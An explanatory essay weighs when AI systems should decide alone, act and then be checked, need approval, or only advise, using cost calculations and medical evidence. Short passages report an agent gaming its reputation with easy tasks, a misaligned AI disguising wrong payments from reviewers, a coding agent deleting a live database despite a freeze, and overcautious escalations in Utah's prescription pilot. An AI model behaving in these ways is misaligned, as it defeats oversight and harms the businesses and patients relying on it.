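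The audit sample has to grow with the payment limit. If an auditor finds no mistakes in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A company that accepts an expected loss of up to €10 per payment would therefore need 300 error-free cases for a limit of €1,000 and 3,000 for a limit of €10,000. Those cases must resemble the ones the AI will handle next. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

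They also recommend automatic cut-offs that withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. The AI should not set its own limits. The news site CyberScoop reports that, under joint guidance from ASD and its international partners, system designers, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

### Where the average misleads

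The comparison treats *h* as the share of the AI's mistakes that the reviewer stops, but a company usually measures it on planted mistakes. The measured value can be far off if the reviewer and the AI find the same cases hard. Suppose half the invoices are easy and half are hard, and the AI makes all its mistakes on the hard ones. The clerk catches every mistake on the easy invoices but only 20% on the hard ones. Mistakes planted evenly among both kinds give an *h* of 0.6, but her catch rate for the AI's own mistakes is only 0.2. In the payment case, approval would then save €3.40 instead of €11.40, and the €3.40 is less than approval costs.

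Ghanem proposes measuring this with a ratio: the share of the AI's own mistakes that the reviewer misses, divided by the share of independently planted mistakes she misses. Here the ratio is 80/40, or 2. A reviewer whose misses were unrelated to the AI's weaknesses would score 1. Replacing the clerk with another AI may not help, because models tend to fail on the same problems. In one experiment Ghanem cites, a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, but the versions still often failed together.

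Mistakes can also happen all at once. With 1,000 payments of €1,000 a day and an error rate of 2%, unchecked mistakes cost €20,000 a day on average. If the mistakes are independent, the company will usually have between 11 and 29 a day. If they all come from a software fault that affects every payment one day in 50, the average is the same, but the company loses €1 million on that day. A company with €500,000 in reserve should first cap what it can lose in a day, then use average costs to choose between the arrangements that stay within the cap.

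A company that doesn't know *q* can calculate the error rate at which its choice would change. In the payment case, approval is worth its cost once *q* exceeds

5 / 570 = 0.9%.

The threshold rises to about 7% with the overloaded reviewer. The file edit has no threshold, because the later check is better than approval whatever the error rate. The company therefore needs only a rough estimate of *q*, unless *q* is close to the threshold.

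Even a rough estimate can fail when someone, such as a fraudster, is trying to cause mistakes. An AI whose aims differ from the company's raises a similar problem. It may have a reason to make a wrong payment look right, and doing so would also lower *h* and *d*.

### How published criteria compare

Many published rules send a case to a person if it meets any one of several conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells an agent to escalate if its probability of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Similarly, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator, suggests human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

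Such rules are easy to follow, but they send too many small cases to people. If nobody can undo an action, approval saves *qhL* in expected losses. With the numbers used here, this exceeds the €5 cost of approval only when a mistake costs more than about €417. For an irreversible €50 payment, approval would save only 60 cents. A reviewer who gets many such payments also has less attention for the large ones.

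A fixed confidence threshold has a similar fault, because the right threshold depends on the cost of asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that must diagnose its own failure. The right repair costs 1 unit, and a wrong first attempt adds 10. The robot can ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If asking costs 3 units, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis is less than 59% likely to be right. If asking costs 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

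Ghanem's scheme for software security is closer to the cost comparison. It caps the level of autonomy based on five properties: how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone can undo it, how urgent the decision is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. In the terms used here, its main levels are as follows.

| Highest arrangement allowed | Conditions |
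|---|---|
| Decision alone | Easy to undo, little harm, a reliable independent check, and little exposure to attackers |
| Act then check, within limits | Too urgent for human review, and either easy to undo or independently checkable; or only one condition short of decision alone |
| Approval first | Serious or hard to undo, with time for an informed review |
| Advice | No good independent check, and either serious or exposed to attackers |

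People always decide some matters, such as changing the AI's limits or retraining it. For software security, Ghanem improves on a calculation with a fixed error rate by considering attackers. But the scheme leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "serious" or "easy to undo", and the cost comparison can help with that.

The two approaches differ on actions that are both urgent and irreversible. Ghanem's conditions would allow the AI to take such an action if an independent check exists. Elsewhere, though, the scheme lets the AI act first and be checked afterward only when the action is reversible, and an action outside those limits should be unavailable to the AI if it can't wait for approval. The cost comparison would let the AI act whenever delay does more harm than the reviewer is likely to prevent.

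Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list eleven characteristics of a task, including reversibility, verifiability and subjectivity. They would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, they would limit access to the task at hand and require human approval where appropriate. Their most useful addition is breaking up a task until someone can verify each part, which raises *h* and *d* instead of taking them as given. They also note that for short, low-stakes tasks the overhead of delegation can exceed the task's value. They don't give a formula for weighing the characteristics, so two companies could apply the framework to the same payment and reach different answers.

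The cost comparison has a weakness too, because a company may have poor estimates of half the numbers in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting mistakes to measure *h*. It also recommends tracking the age of the approval queue and the time reviewers spend on each case, which can indicate that *h* is falling.

### Five predictions

If the comparison is right, it should predict where each arrangement succeeds and fails.

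1. **Approval by an overloaded reviewer adds little.** In a simulation by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 reviews lets through 57% of dangerous actions when every action needs approval. The best policy sends 64% of actions for approval, and 42% of the dangerous ones then get through. The simulation assumes that reviewers tire, so it shows what follows from fatigue but not how much people tire in practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) offers evidence from real reviewers of AI-written code. Their approval rate rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 for Devin, another coding agent, and they scrutinised the code less. Rising approval could partly reflect better code, and it doesn't measure how many faults they missed. The prediction would fail if busy reviewers kept catching the same share of mistakes.

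2. **Limits outperform case-by-case approval when decisions are fast and repeated.** A person can set a limit carefully once, and it then applies to every case at no extra cost. Ghanem makes a closely related prediction: when an AI takes many actions, auditing a sample of those within set limits will catch more mistakes than approving each one. Both predictions depend on a limit that separates dangerous cases from safe ones.

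3. **Urgency can justify a machine's decision even when nobody can undo it.** With an error rate of 2%, a loss of €1,000 and a catch rate of 60%, approval of an irreversible action saves €12. If waiting for the reviewer costs more than that, the AI should act at once. Such decisions should therefore go to machines mainly where waiting does damage of its own. If people could review urgent cases quickly enough to prevent more harm than the delay caused, approval would still be better.

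4. **Totals need limits as well as single acts.** In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation of 50 purchasing agents, individual caps didn't keep the company within its daily limit. Several agents can also do together what none of them could do alone, which is why *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for testing combined actions at the level of the whole system. Companies that cap only individual actions should therefore suffer occasional losses far larger than any cap.

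5. **Reversal works only where an institution provides it.** *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classes moving money as irreversible, but that depends on the bank. If the bank let the company recall payments at a cost of €20, and the company noticed 80% of its mistakes in time, approval would lose €3.70 per payment before its extra cost, and act then check would be the better arrangement for the same AI. Ghanem describes a coding agent that in 2025 deleted a live database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The agent had no way to undo this, but the platform had kept a snapshot from which people could restore the data. The prediction is that act then check will fail where nobody has the records, the authority and the duty to reverse a mistake, however reversible the action looks on paper.

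## Medicine where AI advises the clinician

Most medical AI only advises. The software warns about a prescription, marks a spot on a scan or suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician decides what to do. Researchers have tested much of this software on real patients, so medicine is a good place to check the claims that an overloaded reviewer stops few mistakes and that people look less carefully when a machine is also checking.

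### Medication alerts

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, software compares the order with the patient's record. If the drug could interact badly with another one, or the dose looks too high, it shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert. These systems mostly follow fixed rules, but as with newer AI, a busy doctor has to separate good advice from bad.

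Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, reports average override rates of 46% to 96%. Experts who later examined the overrides judged 29% to 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors ignore good warnings or that the software produces bad ones.

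*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011 at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Doctors accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. If they were typical, doctors accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. Assuming that every acceptance was right, doctors accepted 40 of the 59 alerts they should have accepted, or about 68%.

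These practices had already removed unimportant alerts. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020 (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). The contrast fits the idea that doctors pay more attention when alerts are fewer and better, but the evidence is weak because the two places differ in many other ways. The Medina figure also exaggerates how much advice doctors ignored, since the reason they gave for 60% of the overrides was that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended.

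Making alerts harder to dismiss can delay treatment that patients need. In 2010 Brian Strom and colleagues reported a randomised trial, with 1,981 clinicians, of an alert that was almost impossible to override. It covered one dangerous combination, the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. An alert that a doctor can't dismiss is no longer advice, because it lets the software block even a correct order.

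### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if they get antibiotics and fluids early. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely.

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the sepsis patient higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that this figure ranged from 47% to 83% across several such tests.

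Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from doctors' own suspicions of sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An alert adds little if it is based on what the doctor already suspects. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

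TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins with nurses and intensive-care doctors, did much better. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that, across 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals, the system detected 82% of sepsis cases. Staff evaluated 89% of its alerts, most of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. If an evaluation takes five minutes, staff spend about 13 minutes for every real case that TREWS finds and about 42 minutes for every one that Epic's model finds. The comparison is rough because the clinicians who confirmed the TREWS cases had already seen the alert, which may have influenced them.

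In a study of more than 590,000 encounters, summarised in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a sepsis alert from TREWS within three hours than when they didn't. But response times weren't randomised. Staff recognise a typical case quickly, whereas a patient with confusing symptoms may wait longer and also be harder to save. A well-staffed ward probably answers alerts sooner and also gives better care in other ways. Researchers can adjust for differences in the patients' records, but not for what a nurse noticed only at the bedside. The comparison also doesn't show how patients would have done without the software, since staff who respond promptly to an alert might have spotted the sepsis anyway.

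Randomising the alerts avoids these problems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial at one hospital in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it does not show that alerts save lives.

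Epic has since updated its model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters and found that it ranked patients correctly 82% to 92% of the time but still produced many false alerts. This happens because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose 30 of 1,000 patients have it, and a model detects 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. Staff then get 24 correct alerts and 97 false ones. To keep staff reading alerts, a hospital may have to accept a model that misses more cases or warns later. One hospital using TREWS chose to have the system alert staff only after a sign of organ dysfunction.

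### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

In *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) had 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimates and sometimes with the patient's history. The history made their diagnoses more accurate, while the AI's estimates helped in some cases and hurt in others. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight relative to their own opinion and treated them as new evidence, although they came from the same X-ray the radiologists had just examined. The paper concludes that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with the AI's help. Agarwal and Moehring's later experiment with statements from Wikipedia also supported this conclusion.

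Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in daily practice through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. Meanwhile the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality didn't change.

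This pattern could come from overloaded reviewers who stopped checking or from radiologists who learned that the AI was usually right, and it's impossible to tell which from agreement rates. Radiologists also varied widely, with some rejecting half of the clots the AI reported and others accepting nearly all of them.

Experiments with planted mistakes measure how often clinicians catch them. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, about 80% of ratings were right at every level of experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

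In a smaller study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without an AI's marks. For cancers the AI did not mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This supports the argument that people search less when a machine searches too. Both studies included far more AI mistakes than a radiologist would normally see, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so the exact rates may not apply in a clinic.

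### Language models and physicians

Sánchez also reviews a trial that gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, along with their usual reference works. In a second trial, with 70 physicians, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) customised GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the physician's and list where they agreed and disagreed. The average scores (medians in the first trial) were as follows.

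| Trial | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 physicians, ordinary access to GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 physicians, structured comparison | 75% | 82% if the physician answered first, 85% if the AI did | 87% or 90% |

(Everett and colleagues give the AI's score as 90% in their abstract and 87% in their results.)

The structured comparison helped physicians much more than ordinary access did. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the physicians saw the AI's analysis. But they didn't outperform the AI alone, which is consistent with the meta-analysis of human–AI combinations in other fields. The AI's second opinion also wasn't fully independent. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it appeared to copy some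 of them.

The form of the advice also affects how much it helps. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several forms on physicians reading radiology cases. A bare diagnosis raised their accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, though either gain could be due to chance. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points. A physician can check each step against the image, which is harder to do with a bare conclusion.

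Written cases already contain the facts a physician needs, but in a clinic someone has to get them from the patient. Two recent studies tested language models in that setting. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 660 visits to two clinics in Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later graded both of the worker's plans, usually without knowing which one had been revised.

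The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and found the comments helpful. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and the revisions didn't significantly improve detection of laboratory-confirmed conditions.

This is probably because the good and bad effects of the model's advice largely cancelled out. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, or about 1.25 per patient, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones.

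In a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, the advice was better and the result was similar. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without a language model that commented on their records. Among 9,691 enrolled patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

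Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. The clinical officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%, and the experts considered 72% of these responses unjustified. The Kenyan officers often didn't act on good advice, whereas the health workers in Nigeria couldn't filter out bad advice. Most of the Kenyan patients would have recovered whatever the officer did, which also left little room for improvement.

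Reviewers in both countries rated the notes written with AI more highly. But the physicians who had examined the Nigerian patients saw little or no improvement in the plans, and the Kenyan trial found no clear improvement in patients' health. A hospital that judges an AI by the quality of the notes could easily overestimate its value.

### How AI changed who read what in Swedish breast screening

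The best evidence that AI advice can improve medical decisions comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram for half the women, as is normal in European screening programmes. For the other half, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined how many radiologists read it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

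| AI risk score | Approximate share of mammograms | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One radiologist |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One radiologist, with the AI's marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two radiologists, with the AI's marks |

The software hid the marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading. For the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk, they were also told to call the woman back unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

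Radiologists did 44% fewer readings per woman in the AI group than in the other group (1.15 compared with 2.07). They still found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, with almost the same rate of false alarms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later added the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings. Screening had detected 80.5% of all cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other.

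The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening, but only about 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings (roughly 82 compared with 93), and the second difference could be chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed. It is encouraging that many of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and that Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous early kind. But the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

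Radiologists read every mammogram and decided whom to call back, so the AI only advised on diagnosis. But it decided which women got a second reader. The company in the earlier example similarly had its clerk review only the large payments. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Other studies suggest that the gain isn't limited to one programme. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, though the study wasn't randomised. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another Swedish trial, in which one radiologist with an AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists.

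### Do doctors lose their skill?

A doctor who relies on an AI may become worse at working without it, and then be less able to catch its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark adenomas on the screen, and in one trial of 685 patients this raised the share of examinations that found one from 40% to 55%.

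Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors did without AI at four centres. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

Zhou raises several objections. The study was observational, and it isn't clear how the centres chose which patients to examine without AI after introducing it. The researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas didn't change. The two groups of patients also differed, although the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that makes the decline harder to explain away.

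In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a reply to letters including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating. They add that if using AI does erode doctors' skills, trials may exaggerate its benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may have lost skill by using AI on their other patients.

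A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
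|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors might search less actively while they are used to the AI's help and recover once it is gone. That would still be a problem in a hospital where the AI occasionally fails, because the doctors there would have no time to recover.

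van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI turned off, and separate measurement of how doctors perform with and without it.

### When advice helps, and what a reviewer adds

Sánchez suggests that advice helps most when a clinician can check it with little effort. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a suggested diagnosis may take nearly as much reasoning as making one. The gains in breast screening and from step-by-step explanations fit this idea, as do the poor results from ordinary access to GPT-4, but no trial has tested it directly. Experience with the sepsis systems suggests that alerts must also be right often enough for staff to keep reading them.

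The evidence is less clear on whether the clinician should form an opinion before seeing the AI's. Radiologists in the Swedish trial did so, which probably kept them searching. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did no worse overall, and scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Those physicians worked through written cases and had nothing to search for, so the order may matter more when the main risk is overlooking something.

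The reviewer catch rate, *h*, therefore depends on the reviewer's experience, on how easily they can check the advice, and on whether the AI has raised a false alarm or missed something. These differences are large enough to change who should decide. In the earlier example of an irreversible action, with an error rate of 2% and a loss of €1,000, approval by a reviewer who catches 46% of mistakes saves about €9. With a reviewer who catches 20%, it saves €4, which is less than the €5 that approval costs.

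A hospital, like the manager of the payments office, also needs to count how much good advice its reviewers reject. The Nigerian health workers rejected about two thirds of the model's recommendations, including about two thirds of the bad ones, which would give an *h* of roughly 0.67. But they rejected nearly as large a share of the good ones, so rejecting recommendations at random could have worked almost as well.

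## Medicine where AI makes the decision

Some medical devices act without waiting for a clinician. One kind uses photographs of the eye to determine whether a patient should see a specialist, another adjusts an insulin dose every five minutes, and a defibrillator determines whether to shock a heart. In 2026 Utah began testing an AI that may eventually renew prescriptions by itself. If the earlier predictions are right, such systems should do well where a limit separates safe cases from dangerous ones, or where waiting for a person is itself harmful.

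### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph both eyes. The software gives one of three results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, screen again in 12 months, or retake photographs that are too poor to judge.

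The FDA excluded people already diagnosed with the disease, and pregnant women, in whom it can advance quickly. A mistaken "come back in a year" could do these patients the most harm.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company that makes the software, tested it with colleagues at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had more than mild disease, it would find 87, miss 13 and send 90 others to a specialist unnecessarily.

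An unnecessary referral takes up an appointment, at which the specialist corrects the mistake. A missed case is harder to correct. The disease usually progresses slowly, so the next annual screening may catch it in time, but only if the patient comes back.

Accuracy can also be much lower in routine use. In 2021 Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven screening programs on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. Depending on the program, they detected between 51% and 86% of the cases that needed referral. The study didn't name the programs' makers, so a clinic couldn't use it to avoid the worst program.

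The best argument for these programs is that many patients never see a specialist. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the others. A program that misses 13% of cases can therefore still find far more disease than specialists whom most patients don't visit. But although the AI makes the diagnosis, its referral is only advice to the patient, and nine of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result didn't go on to see a specialist.

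The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability for the software's diagnoses, and American Medical Association policy also places this liability on developers of autonomous systems. That seems right, because a family doctor who can't read retinal photographs has no way to catch a mistake. The clinic is still responsible for using the camera properly and following up on referrals.

### Automated insulin delivery

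People with type 1 diabetes need insulin all the time. Too little damages their organs over years and can make them dangerously ill within a day, while too much can cause a seizure or death within hours. An automated system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control program. One widely used program, Control-IQ, takes a reading every five minutes, predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead, and adjusts insulin delivery based on the prediction.

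| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Action in the standard mode |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce it |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the user's preset rate |
| Above 160 | Increase it |
| Above 180 | Also give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

The correction dose is only 60% of what the program calculates the user needs. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the program predicts 240 and aims for 110. The full dose would be

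(240 − 110) / 50 = 2.6 units,

so the pump gives 1.56. If a faulty sensor is responsible for the prediction and the true level is 140, the full dose could bring it down to 10, which would probably be fatal. The smaller dose would bring it down to 62, which the user can correct with a glass of juice.

Once insulin is under the skin, it keeps working for several hours and nobody can withdraw it. The pump can stop adding more, and the user can eat sugar or take glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. In the terms used earlier, these actions compensate for a wrong dose but don't restore the previous state. If the user's background rate is one unit an hour, the pump would have to stop for more than an hour and a half to offset 1.56 units.

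The program sounds an alarm when glucose is too low or too high, and it returns to the preset rate after about 20 minutes without readings. Users still have to enter their meals and confirm the insulin for them, so a person decides on the largest doses. The program handles the small doses, up to 288 a day, which are too many for anyone to approve individually, especially while asleep.

Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) randomised 168 people to this system or to a sensor and pump without automatic control. Over six months, the share of time glucose was in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and remained at 59% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

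The evidence is weaker on severe lows, in which a person needs someone else's help. Nobody in Brown's trial had one, so the trial can't show a difference. In a 2022 trial of another system, the bionic pancreas, severe lows were more common with automation (17.7 compared with 10.8 per 100 person-years), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Small automatic doses clearly improve everyday control, but these trials were too small to show how the doses affect severe lows, which are rare but which users fear most.

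### Defibrillators

A public defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock might correct. On most models, a bystander presses the button but can't deliver a shock that the device has ruled out. Nobody can undo a shock, but each minute without either a shock or chest compressions lowers the chance of survival by roughly 7% to 10%.

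At US casinos that trained security officers to use defibrillators, 74% of patients who got a shock within three minutes of a witnessed collapse survived, compared with 49% of those who got one later. Making a defibrillator wait a minute for an expert to approve the shock would therefore have to prevent more harm than the delay caused. It almost certainly wouldn't, because the American Heart Association's standard already calls for devices to withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms.

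Acting quickly isn't always better, however, because implanted defibrillators also treat fast rhythms that may stop on their own. In 2012 Arthur Moss and colleagues compared the usual settings, which treated moderately fast rhythms after 2.5 seconds, with two alternatives: waiting 60 seconds, or treating only faster rhythms. Each change cut unnecessary treatment by more than three quarters, and ignoring the slower rhythms also roughly halved deaths. For these slower rhythms, waiting gave the device more information at little risk to the patient.

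### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah law lets the state temporarily waive its rules so that companies can test AI. In October 2025 state officials signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI gives medical advice. That agreement, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), allows the company's AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The service opened to patients in January 2026.

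A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The AI reads the drug and dose and compares them with prescription records in the Surescripts network. It then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it still works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits clinical guidelines, it can approve a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days.

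The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It can only handle drugs on a list that originally had 192, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of refills. It must refer a case to a physician when the information conflicts, the case is complex or the drug may be causing problems. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The drugs on the list range in risk from vitamin E and melatonin to blood thinners such as apixaban. Refusing a renewal is not always the cautious choice. Renewing apixaban for someone who has started to bleed could be fatal, but so could a gap in treatment that leads to a stroke.

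The agreement releases the AI in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Review every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Review every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Review 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

This follows the staged approach described earlier, moving from approval before the AI acts to checks afterward. But in phase 3, physicians don't check most renewals even afterward. Monthly sampling will find at most one wrong renewal in ten, possibly after the patient has finished a 30-day supply. A sample can show that the AI's error rate is rising, but correcting individual mistakes depends mainly on pharmacists and patients. A pharmacist can stop a renewal before the patient gets the drug. Later, a physician can tell the patient to stop taking it, but can't undo the doses already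 taken.

### The first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's data from the pilot's first five months. The AI proposed renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations too cautious.

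For every 1,000 requests, the AI proposed 720 renewals and escalated the other 280. Physicians questioned about 65 of the renewals, and about 87 of the escalations were unnecessary. The state welcomed the caution. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time, but it is a sensible way for a new system to err as long as the patient doesn't run out of pills while waiting.

The 65 questioned renewals are harder to interpret, because a missing laboratory result may or may not matter. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. The company had rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as none, minor or minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities.

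Doctronic supplied these reports to the state. Its agreement requires the reviewers to be licensed physicians but not to be independent of the company, and it calls for observations from the company's "in-house licensed physicians". The reviewers also judged most cases from information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, a physician reading its notes might approve the renewal for the same reason the AI proposed it. The 91% is therefore good evidence that the AI applies guidelines to its notes much as a physician would, but weak evidence that the notes are complete.

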